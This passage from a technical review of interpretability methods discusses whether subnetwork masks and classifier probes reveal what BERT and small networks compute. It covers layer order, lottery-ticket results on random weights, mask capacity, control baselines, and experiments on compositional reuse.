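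One of their measures is the expected layer. They train a series of classifiers, each with access to one more layer than the last, and record the gain $\Delta_\ell$ in score when layer $\ell$ joins. The expected layer is the average of the layer numbers, weighted by these gains:

$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell}$$

If layer 1 adds 10 points, layer 2 adds 5 and layer 10 adds 1, the expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 5 + 10 × 1)/16, or about 1.9. A task can therefore have a low expected layer even if its hardest cases aren't solved until layer 10.

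Masking uses a different measure, the number of weights that a subnetwork keeps, so agreement between the two methods would be some evidence for the order they find. Both methods place parts of speech before parsing. The position of names is less certain. Tenney and colleagues place names after parsing in their abstract, but they omit names from the order stated in their results and report a low expected layer for them. The last step in the order from the masks, parses before names, therefore has less support than the abstract suggests.

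### Other evidence on the order of layers

Other studies support a loose version of the order, in which simpler properties tend to come earlier, but give reasons to doubt that each task has its own place. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, trained classifier probes on a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one for tagging, parsing, names and linking expressions that refer to the same thing. They found roughly the same pipeline in both models, but parts of speech differed from one another. Classifiers on all 13 levels of both models, from the embeddings to the top layer, agreed on the correct tag for 85 percent of the test words. Among the remaining 1,720 words, scores for closed classes such as determiners and pronouns rose over about six layers, then levelled off. Scores for verbs kept improving for longer than those for nouns, while adjectives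 and adverbs became harder to recognize towards the top. A single position for "parts of speech" therefore averages over word classes with different patterns across the layers.

The evidence on BERT is also mixed. *A Primer in BERTology* notes that the pipeline account places tagging in the early layers, while other results showed tagging working best from the middle layers. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) ranked neurons by their importance for linguistic tasks and found that BERT's top neurons were spread over all its layers, while those of other models were in fewer layers. This is in tension with the concentrated subnetworks of Cao and colleagues, although ranking neurons in BERT's vectors and masking its weights need not select the same parts.

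Information can also be easiest to read in one layer after entering the model in another. Kunz and Kuhlmann separated the two by measuring what each layer adds to the one below it:

$$\text{gain}_i = \text{Acc}([\text{layer } i;\ \text{layer } i-1]) - \text{Acc}(\text{layer } i-1)$$

The brackets mean that the classifier receives the vectors of both layers side by side. In English BERT, a classifier predicted the position of a word's parent best from layer 5, but the largest gain came at layer 1. For parts of speech, the first three layers accounted for 75 to 83 percent of the total gain.

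Kunz and Kuhlmann also tested whether harder versions of a task emerge in later layers. They expected words with an unusual tag, such as "run" as a noun, to need deeper layers than words with their most frequent tag. Across seven BERT models, each for a different language, the largest gain for unusual tags came at layer 1.3 on average, earlier than the 2.1 for most frequent tags. The order of tasks varied between models, so it is risky to generalize from the one English model that Cao and colleagues masked.

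Results from newer models don't clearly support the idea that each linguistic property has a fixed place in the network either. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, for a word's dictionary form and for its inflection, such as tense or number. In nearly all of them, the dictionary form was easiest to recover from the earliest layers. Inflection could be recovered from every layer, and for English a linear classifier reached an accuracy between 0.9 and 1.0 at each one, so no single layer stood out as responsible for it.

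These studies all depend on trained classifiers. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) argue in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* that such probes never settled the question of order, because a probe may learn the property it is meant to detect. They offer evidence from ablation instead. They call a token's vector a magnet if the angle between it and the other vectors in a text predicts how long those vectors are. Vectors that point the same way as a magnet are short if the magnet is repelling and long if it is attracting. In the early layers of five models, the repelling magnets were mostly function words such as "the" and "was".

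Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT for separate tasks and replaced strong magnets with zeros, removing equal numbers of random tokens for comparison. Removing early repelling magnets cut part-of-speech accuracy from 91 percent to below 10 percent but spared tasks that depend on meaning, and removing late attracting magnets had the reverse effect. This supports a division between early syntax and late meaning, but setting a token's vector to zero deletes the word that the tagger has to label, while a model judging the whole sentence can still use the other words. The other tasks were sentiment analysis and question answering, so the experiment doesn't test whether BERT finds names after parsing the sentence.

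## What a mask can extract from random weights

The case for using masks as probes depends on the assumption that choosing among fixed weights leaves little room to learn a task. The part-of-speech scores on reset BERT cast doubt on this assumption. Experiments on image classifiers had given stronger reason for doubt two years before subnetwork probing appeared, when masks over untrained networks came close to the accuracy of ordinary training.

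### Untrained networks that classify images

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, came across the effect while studying a pruning procedure that trains a network, removes the weights that ended up small, returns the others to their random starting values and trains again. They measured the network's accuracy before the second round of training. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the masked, untrained network scored nearly 40 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Their explanation is that many of the removed weights were shrinking during the first round, so setting them to zero completes a change that training had begun.

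They then trained masks directly on networks whose weights kept their random values. The best masks reached 95.3 percent accuracy on MNIST and 65.4 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they also scaled up the kept weights in each layer to make up for the missing ones, the masks reached 97.8 and 76.3 percent, compared with 97.7 and 78.3 percent for ordinary training of the same networks.

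Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, moved to ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs. They gave each weight a trainable score and kept only the highest-scoring weights, a fixed share of each layer. In an untrained Wide ResNet-50, a large image network, they kept 30 percent of the weights (20.6 million) and got 73.3 percent accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. Training all 69 million weights of the Wide ResNet-50 gives 78.1 percent. Neither study trained a final layer, so these masks worked without the help of a head trained on labels, which subnetwork probing has.

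Accuracy seems to depend heavily on the number of available subnetworks. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ramanujan and colleagues, accuracy was best when they kept between 30 and 70 percent of the weights, and the number of possible subnetworks is largest when half the weights are kept. Accuracy also rose when they kept the same number of weights but chose them from a wider network. Training can also succeed without removing weights. In *Slot Machines* (2021), each connection has two fixed random values and training only chooses between them, which takes one bit per connection, like a weight mask. A small network trained this way reached 97.0 percent on MNIST.

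Transformers behave similarly. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021), Shen, Yao and colleagues built networks from a single random layer, repeated through the stack with a different mask each time. They trained the masks for translation and scored the networks with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Networks that kept half of the random weights scored 29.45 from German to English and 17.29 from English to German, compared with 34.66 and 27.51 for trained models.

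### Why random weights are enough

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, showed that such subnetworks exist in large enough random networks. For any target network with ReLU units and weights of limited size, a random network that is twice as deep and sufficiently wide very probably contains a subnetwork with almost the same output for every input of limited size. The proof essentially matches each target weight with a random weight close to it. This requires many random weights, because if they are spread evenly between −1 and 1, only about one in 1,000 lies within 0.001 of a given target.

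Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, found a much cheaper way, which is to add several random weights together. Suppose the target is 0.40 and the random weights are 0.37, −0.52, 0.81, −0.14 and 0.26. The closest single weight is 0.37, with an error of 0.03. Keeping the last four gives

$$-0.52 + 0.81 - 0.14 + 0.26 = 0.41,$$

with an error of only 0.01. Five weights have 32 possible sums, counting the one that keeps nothing, and each further weight doubles the number. With 15 random weights there are 32,768 sums, and on average about 16 of them lie within 0.001 of 0.40. Fifteen weights are therefore usually enough for a precision that takes about 1,000 candidates when only one may stay. In general, the number of weights needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$ instead of $1/\epsilon$.

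A network can form these sums because a signal can take several parallel routes. Suppose an input $x$ reaches $n$ hidden units through the weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and the next layer adds up the units' outputs. If the mask keeps only the routes in a set $S$, the result is

$$\Big(\sum_{i \in S} a_i\Big)\, x,$$

which is close to $0.40\,x$ if the kept weights add up to about 0.40. ReLU units complicate this by replacing negative values with zero, so the proof treats positive and negative inputs separately. It uses two random layers to imitate each layer of the target, which is why the random network has to be twice as deep. Pensia and colleagues prove that the width needs to exceed the target's only by a logarithmic factor, and that for two-layer networks this is close to the best possible. One random network then contains approximations of every target of a given size.

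These proofs did not cover attention. An attention head multiplies the tokens' vectors by two matrices, called query and key, to work out how strongly one token should draw on another. Masking a single random matrix cannot imitate an arbitrary one, because each entry can only keep its value or become zero. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, got around this by noting that the query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ affect the result only through their product. Each entry of the product is already a sum:

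$$(W_Q W_K^{\top})_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (W_Q)_{ik}\,(W_K)_{jk}$$

The masks determine which terms stay, so the argument about sums applies without extra layers. The same reasoning covers the head's two other matrices, which also form a product. In a test on one attention head, the error fell roughly as $0.8\,e^{-0.06n}$, so about 38 more hidden dimensions cut it to a tenth. Otsuka and colleagues extend the theorem to whole transformers, but only ones without the normalization layers that BERT and GPT-2 have.

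*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had used a similar argument to warn that if pruning a larger random transformer can approximate any transformer, a weight matrix viewed in isolation may reveal little about what the whole network does.

The theorem guarantees that a good mask exists, but not that training will find it. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about hard computational problems, no efficient method can always find the best mask. No efficient method can always find the best weights for even small networks either, yet training them works well in practice. The theorem also requires the random network to be larger than its target. This does little to rule out extracting a part-of-speech tagger from a randomly initialized BERT, because a program for that task can be far smaller than BERT.

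### How much the granularity limits a mask

All these results concern masks over single weights, whereas Cao and colleagues used one mask entry per neuron in their main experiments. Malach and colleagues prove that, in networks with one hidden layer, masking whole neurons is only as powerful as leaving the hidden layer random and training the layer above it, and cannot efficiently approximate even a single ReLU unit. A neuron mask keeps or drops all of a unit's incoming weights together, so it cannot choose a separate set of weights to approximate each target weight. The restriction is probably weaker in a deep model such as BERT, because masking a neuron in one layer also changes what every later layer receives.

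Counting the possible masks gives a limit that holds at any depth. With 17 parts of speech, there are $17^n$ ways to tag $n$ words. A mask with $N$ entries selects one of $2^N$ subnetworks. It can therefore produce every possible tagging of those words only if

$$2^N \ge 17^n, \quad \text{that is,} \quad n \le \frac{N}{\log_2 17} \approx \frac{N}{4.09}.$$

The table applies this to the mask sizes that Cao and colleagues give for BERT.

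| What one entry switches | Entries | Possible masks | Most words with arbitrary tags that the mask alone could always fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A matrix | 72 | about 4.7 × 10²¹ | 17 |
| A neuron | 55,296 | a number with 16,646 digits | about 13,500 |
| A single weight | 42,467,328 | a number with 12.8 million digits | about 10.4 million |

The English Web Treebank, a standard collection for part-of-speech tagging, has 204,607 training words (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023, *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*). Without help from the trained head, a neuron mask could fit independent random tags for at most 7 percent of these words. A weight mask has enough entries for all of them 50 times over. So the claim that masks have little capacity to learn is correct for matrix masks, partly correct for neuron masks and wrong for weight masks.

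A mask's short description limits memorization, but the mask can still select complex behaviour because the bit count excludes the frozen weights, which determine what each mask entry does. If a model contained a complete parser that another component was suppressing, one bit could be enough to enable it, whereas one bit would do almost nothing useful in a random network.

The bit count also does not measure how many of the possible masks the search can find. Ramanujan and colleagues' search found more accurate subnetworks than Zhou and colleagues' search did on the same kinds of random network. A mask's low score can therefore mean either that no good mask exists or that the search missed one.

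### Masks that replace fine-tuning

In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) applied masks to pretrained weights rather than random ones, with the aim of saving memory. A model fine-tuned for a new task needs a full copy of its weights, at 32 bits each, while a mask needs one bit per weight. They trained masks for BERT, its variant RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT on eleven tasks, including tagging parts of speech, finding names, judging sentiment and choosing the likely continuation of a text.

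For BERT, they masked the top ten of the twelve layers, which hold about 71 million weights, and began with 5 percent of those weights switched off. Starting with 95 percent off worked badly because it discarded most of what BERT had learned in pretraining, and starting with only 1 percent off also hurt performance. They left the final classifier's weights untrained at their random values and gave them their own mask, so no trained head complicates the interpretation.

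| Task | BERT, mask | BERT, fine-tuning | RoBERTa, mask | RoBERTa, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.7 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| Names | 94.5 | 94.6 | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.2 | 93.3 | 94.5 | 95.0 |
| Likely continuation | 80.3 | 80.9 | 82.1 | 83.4 |
| Whether one text implies another | 69.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 78.2 |

On BERT, masking scored within 0.7 points of fine-tuning on all eleven tasks. Its one large failure was with RoBERTa on the last task in the table, which has the smallest training set (2,500 examples).

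Successful fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model could already do the task, because fine-tuning can build new skills on top of old ones. If a mask does equally well, that isn't proof either. Zhao and colleagues report several signs that masking works as a form of fine-tuning. In a plot of BERT's sentence vectors before masking, positive and negative film reviews were mixed together. After masking, they formed two groups that a straight line could almost separate, much as they did after fine-tuning. The plot shows only the top layer, so BERT may have already separated the reviews in a lower layer.

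Zhao and colleagues also mixed the weights of a masked model $W_1$ with those of a fine-tuned model $W_0$:

$$W(\gamma) = W_0 + \gamma\,(W_1 - W_0), \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1$$

Accuracy stayed high for every mixture of the masked and fine-tuned weights. Two unrelated solutions would normally have a region of poor accuracy between them, so masking and fine-tuning seem to find closely related solutions. Repeating the mask training with different random seeds produced different masks with similar scores, so a weight mask of this kind doesn't identify one set of weights as the place where BERT performs a task.

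This evidence is strongest against weight masks. Zhao and colleagues did not test neuron masks, which have far fewer possible settings. Cao and colleagues' neuron masks performed worse than fine-tuning on trained BERT, which suggests that neuron masks may be less able to build new skills but doesn't show that they can't build any.

### What a random-model control can rule out

The random-model control replaces the trained weights with random ones and keeps the architecture, labels and training procedure the same. If a mask does as well on the random model, its success on the trained model is not evidence of anything the model learned. If it does much worse, pretraining must have contributed something, because only the weights differ. Studies of subroutines and of string operations rely on the same comparison.

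Pretraining may still have contributed only better parts for a mask to use. A pretrained model has embeddings that group words by their use, and attention heads that pick out particular neighbours. A mask might combine these into a parser that the full model never runs. It would then score well on the trained model and badly on the random one, just as it would if the full model did parse sentences.

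In their translation experiments, Shen and colleagues gave their random transformer the embedding layers of a trained translation model and left everything else random. This raised the masked network's English-to-German score from 17.29 to 20.35 BLEU. Embeddings treat each word separately and cannot translate a sentence by themselves, so the mask must have selected random weights that make use of them. With these embeddings and a random layer twice as wide, the masked network reached 25.24 BLEU, or 92 percent of the trained model's score.

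How the random weights are drawn also affects what a mask can extract. In Ramanujan and colleagues' Wide ResNet-50, the mask reached 73.3 percent on ImageNet when the weights within a layer all had the same size and differed only in sign, but 67.95 percent when they were drawn from a normal distribution. Otsuka and colleagues trained masks on random networks with the architecture of GPT-2 and found that multiplying the query and key weights by about 2.8 made the subnetworks better at predicting text. A control with an unfavourable kind of randomness will make the mask look less capable than it is. Trying several kinds and reporting the highest score would be a stricter test.

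The test data can distort the comparison in the opposite direction, by hiding a real difference between trained and random models. Ray Choudhury and Kalra examined 17 datasets used with classifier probes and found that many test items also occur in the training data. In the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed newspaper text, looking up each word's tag in the training data gives the right answer for 97 percent of test words. They removed the words that this method gets right and tested the same classifiers again. The accuracy of the classifier with one hidden layer fell from about 97 to 84 percent on BERT's vectors and from about 83 to 49 percent on a random BERT's, so the gap grew from 14 points to 35.

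The pattern was similar for names in the 2003 competition data that Cao and colleagues used, but filtering did not separate the models in every test. A linear classifier that judged whether two words in the Penn Treebank were directly linked in the parse still scored 64.5 percent on BERT and 63.1 percent on the random version after filtering. These results all come from classifier probes, but a mask can also exploit repeated words, so filtering might widen the small part-of-speech gap between trained BERT and the version with a reset encoder. Filtering would not settle whether the trained weights already perform the task or only provide better material for it.

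### Arbitrary labels on the pretrained model

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which give each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary tag, would address that problem more directly. They keep BERT's pretrained weights but change the task to one that BERT cannot have learned. If a mask scored as well on the arbitrary tags as on the real ones, that would show that masking can create a new ability from the pretrained weights, possibly with help from the head. If it scored much worse, the richness of the pretrained weights alone would not explain its success on the real tags.

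Nobody appears to have published this test with masks over a pretrained language model. The training procedure would stay the same, and only the labels would change. Hewitt and Liang also designed a control task for parsing, where the claims made about masks are more interesting than for parts of speech.

A low score on arbitrary tags would still leave some doubt about whether BERT itself tags words. Real parts of speech follow regularities that arbitrary tags lack, so they could be easier to build from BERT's parts with a mask. A stricter test would add a task that follows a regular rule but doesn't help predict missing words.

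A high score for a mask on arbitrary tags would also need careful interpretation, because these tags depend only on the identity of the word. In ELMo, this information is easiest to use in the word embeddings. Voita and Titov's classifier became less accurate on arbitrary tags with each layer above them, reaching only 89.4 percent on the second layer, with a description length of 612 kilobits. Because a mask over BERT can weaken the upper layers, it might beat a classifier on BERT's top layer at arbitrary tags without being better at memorizing. A fair comparison would give the classifier access to the embeddings as well.

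## Addition, multiplication and reuse in small networks

Nobody knows in advance which steps BERT takes to process a sentence, so it is hard to check whether a mask has found them. Csordás and colleagues instead worked with small networks and tasks with obvious parts, such as addition and multiplication. They trained each network on a whole task, froze it, trained a mask on one part of the task and examined the weights the mask kept. Later studies of compositional subroutines, the simpler rules that make up a harder task, adopted these tests.

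Csordás and colleagues mask single weights, the granularity that gives a mask the most room to create new abilities. This risk is lower in their design because there is no trained head and because each mask trains on examples of a kind that the network can already handle, so it only has to select existing weights. To test whether masks change the computation, they also masked only the layers near the input or only those near the output. If a mask had assembled a new computation, the masked layers would probably not work with the unmasked ones. Accuracy fell only slightly, except in a very large feedforward network (one that passes its input once through a stack of layers) with its early layers masked.

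### Specialization and reuse

Specialization means that a network uses different weights for different functions, and reuse means that it uses the same weights wherever it needs the same function. Csordás and colleagues treat both as matters of degree.

Specialization protects what a network has learned, because further training on one function doesn't change the weights used for the others. Reuse makes learning more efficient. Suppose a network must compute both $a \times b$ and $(c + d) \times e$, where each letter is a single digit. If the network uses one multiplier for both, every example of either kind trains it. The multiplier also learns to handle larger numbers than it would from $a \times b$ alone, because $c + d$ can reach 18.

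To compare the sets of weights $A$ and $B$ that two masks keep, Csordás and colleagues use two measures of overlap:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \text{IoMin} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of weights two masks share by the number that at least one of them keeps. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) divides the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask. If the addition mask keeps 100 weights, the multiplication mask keeps 380 and they share 60, then IoU is 60/420, or 0.14, and IoMin is 60/100, or 0.60. If the multiplication mask included all 100 of the addition weights, IoMin would be 1 but IoU only 0.26. IoU can therefore be low just because one function needs many more weights than the other.

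It is unclear how much sharing a good solution should have, so Csordás and colleagues rely mainly on how accuracy changes when they remove a set of weights.

### Addition and multiplication

In the test of specialization, a network receives two two-digit numbers and a signal indicating whether to add or multiply them, and must give the last two digits of the result. For example, the answer to 75 + 85 is 60. Both operations use the same 42 input units and 20 output units, which favours sharing. Csordás and colleagues trained a feedforward network with five layers of 2,000 units, and an LSTM, until both were almost perfect. They then trained one mask on addition problems and another on multiplication problems.

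The multiplication mask kept 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask. In both networks, the two masks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Csordás and colleagues interpret this as some tendency towards specialization, and suggest that the input and output layers may contain the mechanism for switching between operations.

They also gave each subnetwork problems of the other kind. Csordás (2023), in *Systematic Generalization in Connectionist Models*, his doctoral thesis, lists the percentage of answers that matched the sum, the product or neither:

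| Network | Mask trained on | Problems given | Sum | Product | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Addition | Multiplication | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Feedforward | Multiplication | Addition | 1 | 98 | 2 |
| LSTM | Addition | Multiplication | 21 | 3 | 75 |
| LSTM | Multiplication | Addition | 2 | 28 | 70 |

The feedforward network carried out the operation its mask was trained on. This is partly because the input unit that signals multiplication is always zero during training on addition, so its weights do nothing and the sparsity penalty switches them off. The multiplication signal then can't affect the subnetwork's output. The same is true of the LSTM, but its subnetworks mostly gave answers that fit neither operation. Csordás and colleagues take this as a sign that the LSTM's two operations are more intertwined.

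Ablation confirms that the separation is limited. With addition's weights removed, the feedforward network still solved 69 percent of multiplication problems and 13 percent of addition problems. Removing multiplication's larger set of weights reduced accuracy to 17 percent on multiplication and 20 percent on addition. In the LSTM, either removal reduced accuracy on both operations to 6 percent or less. The result also depends on network size. Much smaller networks can solve the task, and networks with little spare capacity tend to share more weights.

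The LSTM's operations may still be separate in a way that a weight mask cannot show. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks that had learned eleven cognitive tasks. In networks that used tanh, as LSTMs do, they could not selectively damage one of two unrelated tasks by removing neurons (their index of selective damage was 0.00). Removing directions in activation space, each of which can involve every neuron, raised the index to as much as 0.47. Each weight connects particular neurons, so masks over weights may miss this kind of separation too.

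Granularity also affects how much tasks appear to share circuits in current language models. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) estimated how much each part of five models contributed to six tasks, without training masks, and took the most important parts as the circuit. When the parts were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, one of their two estimation methods gave circuits for different tasks an average IoU of 0.56. Removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. When the parts were single neurons, removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another's. Overlap also depends on the search method. For the same task, the two methods found circuits of heads and blocks with an IoU of only 0.23.

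### The same addition twice

To test reuse, Csordás and colleagues gave networks two pairs of numbers and asked for both sums, $a + b$ and $c + d$. Each pair had its own input and output units. Both pairs used the same range of numbers and the same operation, so one adder could serve both. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, with zeros in place of the other, because the same units cannot hold two sums at once. The LSTM received both pairs together in one version and sequentially in another.

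They trained a mask on each pair and then inverted it. The table gives the accuracy of the remaining network in percent, where guessing would score 1%.

| Network | Weights removed | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for pair 1 | 20 | 94 |
| Feedforward | Those for pair 2 | 92 | 21 |
| LSTM, pairs together | Those for pair 1 | 2 | 100 |
| LSTM, pairs together | Those for pair 2 | 99 | 2 |
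| LSTM, one pair at a time | Those for pair 1 | 4 | 96 |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | Those for pair 2 | 99 | 3 |

The feedforward network still scored 94 percent on pair 2 without the weights for pair 1, so it can add pair 2 with other weights. If it had a single adder for both pairs, removing the weights for pair 1 would have removed that adder, and pair 2 would have failed too. The 20 percent score on pair 1 is weaker evidence for separate adders, because pair 1 would fail even if the removal only cut it off from its own input and output units.

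In a further experiment, Csordás and colleagues left the input and output layers intact and removed only the hidden weights that belonged to one pair. The network then scored around 90 percent on both pairs, including the one whose hidden weights were gone, so it must have spare adders. Perhaps each adder could serve either pair and the two masks happened to select different ones, which would make reuse look rarer than it is.

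One of their sanity checks makes this unlikely. They copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other, which made the pairs indistinguishable to the hidden layers. When they retrained the masks, the two masks shared almost all their hidden weights. Masks can find a shared adder when there is one, so the low overlap in the original network probably reflects a real difference in how it handles the two pairs.

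The researchers also found little reuse in a longer sequence of tasks. Each task was to recognize handwritten digits after its own fixed rearrangement of the pixels. The network got a new first layer for each task, which could undo the rearrangement and let the later layers stay the same. Weights that earlier tasks had used in the later layers were frozen but still available. While the network had free weights left, each new task shared less than 20 percent of its later-layer weights with earlier tasks. Sharing increased only when the free weights ran out, or when the researchers set the masks to favour old weights from the start.

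Csordás and colleagues suspect that reuse is difficult because the network has to move information around. To reuse an adder, it must bring $c$ and $d$ to the adder in the same form as $a$ and $b$, then send the result elsewhere. Ordinary weights transform a signal as they pass it on, and training does not seem to find weights that preserve its form. Attention solves only part of the problem. In $a \times b + c \times d$, a transformer can use the same multiplier for both products in one layer. In $a \times b \times c$, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, which normally has its own weights.

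A recent experiment supports this explanation. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks on five functions, including $a + b$, $a \times b$ and $a(a + b)$, with a sparsity penalty on the weights themselves. They extracted the subnetwork of weights that mattered most for each function, then reused the adder and multiplier to compute $a(a + b)$ by manually feeding the adder's output into the multiplier together with $a$. This required no retraining, and at the stronger penalties it was at least as accurate as the full network.

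The five functions used the same inputs but separate outputs, and they shared more weights near the input than near the output. In the addition and multiplication task, where both operations use the same inputs and outputs, sharing was highest at both ends. With two separate pairs, there was no sharing in the input or output layers. These results fit Csordás and colleagues' view that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves the network than on whether the functions are alike.

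### Commands and school mathematics

If networks relearn a function for each place where they need it, they should have trouble with familiar words in new combinations. *Generalization without systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced the SCAN dataset to test this. A network must translate commands into moves, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. In one version, the training data contain "jump" only by itself but include other verbs in combinations such as "walk twice", and the test consists of combinations with "jump". Another version holds out a turning command in the same way, and a third tests on longer outputs than those in training. Networks usually do badly on these tests.

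Csordás and colleagues consider two explanations for these failures. A network may have the right general procedure but too little evidence that "jump" behaves like the other verbs. Or it may lack a general procedure and just match patterns to particular moves, so new combinations require new weights.

To separate the two explanations, they first trained an LSTM and a transformer on a random sample of all SCAN commands, so both networks learned "jump" in combinations. They then froze the weights, trained a mask on the restricted training data, where "jump" occurs only alone, and tested the resulting subnetwork on combinations with "jump". The full network could already handle these commands, so a lack of evidence during the original training could not fully explain any failure.

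Accuracy still fell sharply in both networks, while masks trained on the full range of commands did well on the same tests. In the LSTM, the restricted mask removed almost half of the output-layer weights for JUMP, far more than for any other move.

They ran a similar experiment on the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school-level problems written as text. They chose five kinds of problem: adding or subtracting, solving linear equations, differentiating, sorting numbers and collecting terms. For each kind, they trained a transformer on easy, medium and hard problems, then trained a mask on only the easy ones. The subnetwork did worse on hard problems in every case, although the same rules apply at all levels. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the hard set also contains some easy problems, which a subnetwork could solve even if it failed on all the others.

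Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks' solutions are not compositional. In their conference slides, they call what the networks learned a "non-universal, pattern recognition-like solution".

### Weights that the training subset did not need

Another possible explanation is that the sparsity penalty removed weights that belong to a general rule. Csordás and colleagues argue that the restricted data contain enough information to infer all the rules of SCAN. But mask training keeps only the weights that help enough on the examples it is given, rather than inferring rules from them.

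Suppose four units each add 1 to the score for JUMP. The best competing move scores 1.5 when the command is just "jump" and 2.5 when "jump" is in the middle of a longer command. With all four units, JUMP scores 4 and the network is right in both cases. A mask trained on "jump" alone can drop two of the units, because a score of 2 is still higher than 1.5, but the subnetwork then fails on the longer command, where 2 is lower than 2.5. Yet all four units served the same rule, and none was specific to a combination.

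Their experiment on photographs shows that masks readily discard such weights. They trained masks on nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, and in a small network accuracy on the missing class dropped by 40 to 60 percent while accuracy on the other classes hardly changed. This is expected, since a mask trained without airplanes doesn't need features that only help to recognize airplanes. The argument from SCAN needs a stronger premise, namely that a compositional network would need no weights for "jump twice" beyond those it uses for "jump" and "walk twice".

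To avoid too strong a penalty, Csordás and colleagues raised it until accuracy on the full task began to fall, then lowered it until the subnetwork performed adequately, for example at more than 95 percent of the original accuracy. This shows that the search keeps the necessary weights when the training examples require them. It cannot show what happens to weights that matter only for the missing examples, because the full data used to train these masks included those examples.

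The length test has a more specific problem, because their transformer marked each word with its absolute position. Training a mask on short outputs does not favor keeping weights that matter only at later positions. Csordás later found that how positions are encoded makes a large difference in ordinary training. When he trained transformers on SCAN outputs of up to 27 tokens and tested them on longer ones, median accuracy was 30 percent with absolute positions and 100 percent with relative ones. With a limit of 22 tokens, relative positions raised the median only from 0 to 20 percent. In that version, 80 percent of the test commands involve combinations missing from the training data, so new combinations remained difficult even with relative positions.

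The "jump" result is still evidence against the simplest compositional solution. If a network stored the move for "jump" and copied it wherever the command required, "jump" alone and "walk twice" should together use nearly everything that "jump twice" needs, but the masks show that they do not. This falls well short of showing that the network has separate weights for each combination. A sharper test would train a mask on half of the combinations with "jump" and test it on the other half. If each combination had its own weights, the subnetwork should fail there too. *Break It Down*, by Lepori and colleagues, instead looks for the simpler rules directly.

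## Subroutines in image models and a small BERT

In *Break It Down*, Lepori and colleagues chose tasks made of two known rules. For each rule, they trained a mask, removed the weights it kept, and checked whether the model could still apply the other rule. They tested image models and BERT-Small, a four-layer version of BERT. Half of the conditions passed this check.

The study tested for structural compositionality, the extent to which a network breaks a task into subroutines, implements each in a separate part of the network, and combines the results. Alternatively, a network may match each new input to templates learned from the training examples, without dividing the task.

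A model can answer correctly whether or not it represents color and shape separately. Lepori and colleagues argue that wrong answers on new combinations are also inconclusive, because a model that does represent them separately may still call a blue circle red if it has learned to expect red much more often than blue. They therefore look for evidence in the model's weights.

### Two rules in one task

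The image task comes from *A Benchmark for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (Zerroug, Vaishnav and colleagues, 2022). A model sees four images, three of which follow a rule, and must pick the one that breaks it. Guessing gives 25 percent accuracy. The benchmark has 103 rules. Nine use a single relation, such as size or position, and 94 combine several. The shapes are random closed outlines, so memorizing particular shapes does not help.

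Lepori and colleagues built each image rule from two of three relations: whether one shape is inside another, whether shapes touch, and how many shapes there are. Under the rule that combines inside and contact, three of the four images show a small shape inside a larger one and touching its outline. In the fourth, the small shape might be inside the larger one without touching it, or touch it from outside.

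The language task works the same way with four sentences. If the rule is that the subject and the verb are both singular, "The farmer near the clerks knows many people" follows it. "The farmers near the clerk knows many people" breaks it because the subject is plural, and "The farmer near the clerks know many people" breaks it because the verb is plural. The two subroutines are recognizing the grammatical number of the subject and that of the verb. Other versions test pronouns such as "himself" and "themselves" instead of verbs.

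For each combination, Lepori and colleagues train a model on the combined rule until its accuracy is above 90 percent, then freeze it. They then use continuous sparsification to train a mask over the model's weights on one subroutine. For the inside subroutine, three images have one shape inside another and the fourth does not, and whether the shapes touch doesn't affect the answer.

They test the resulting subnetwork on two sets of problems. The odd image breaks only the inside rule in one set and only the contact rule in the other. Then they invert the mask and run both tests again. They repeat the whole procedure with a mask for contact.

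### What each kind of solution predicts

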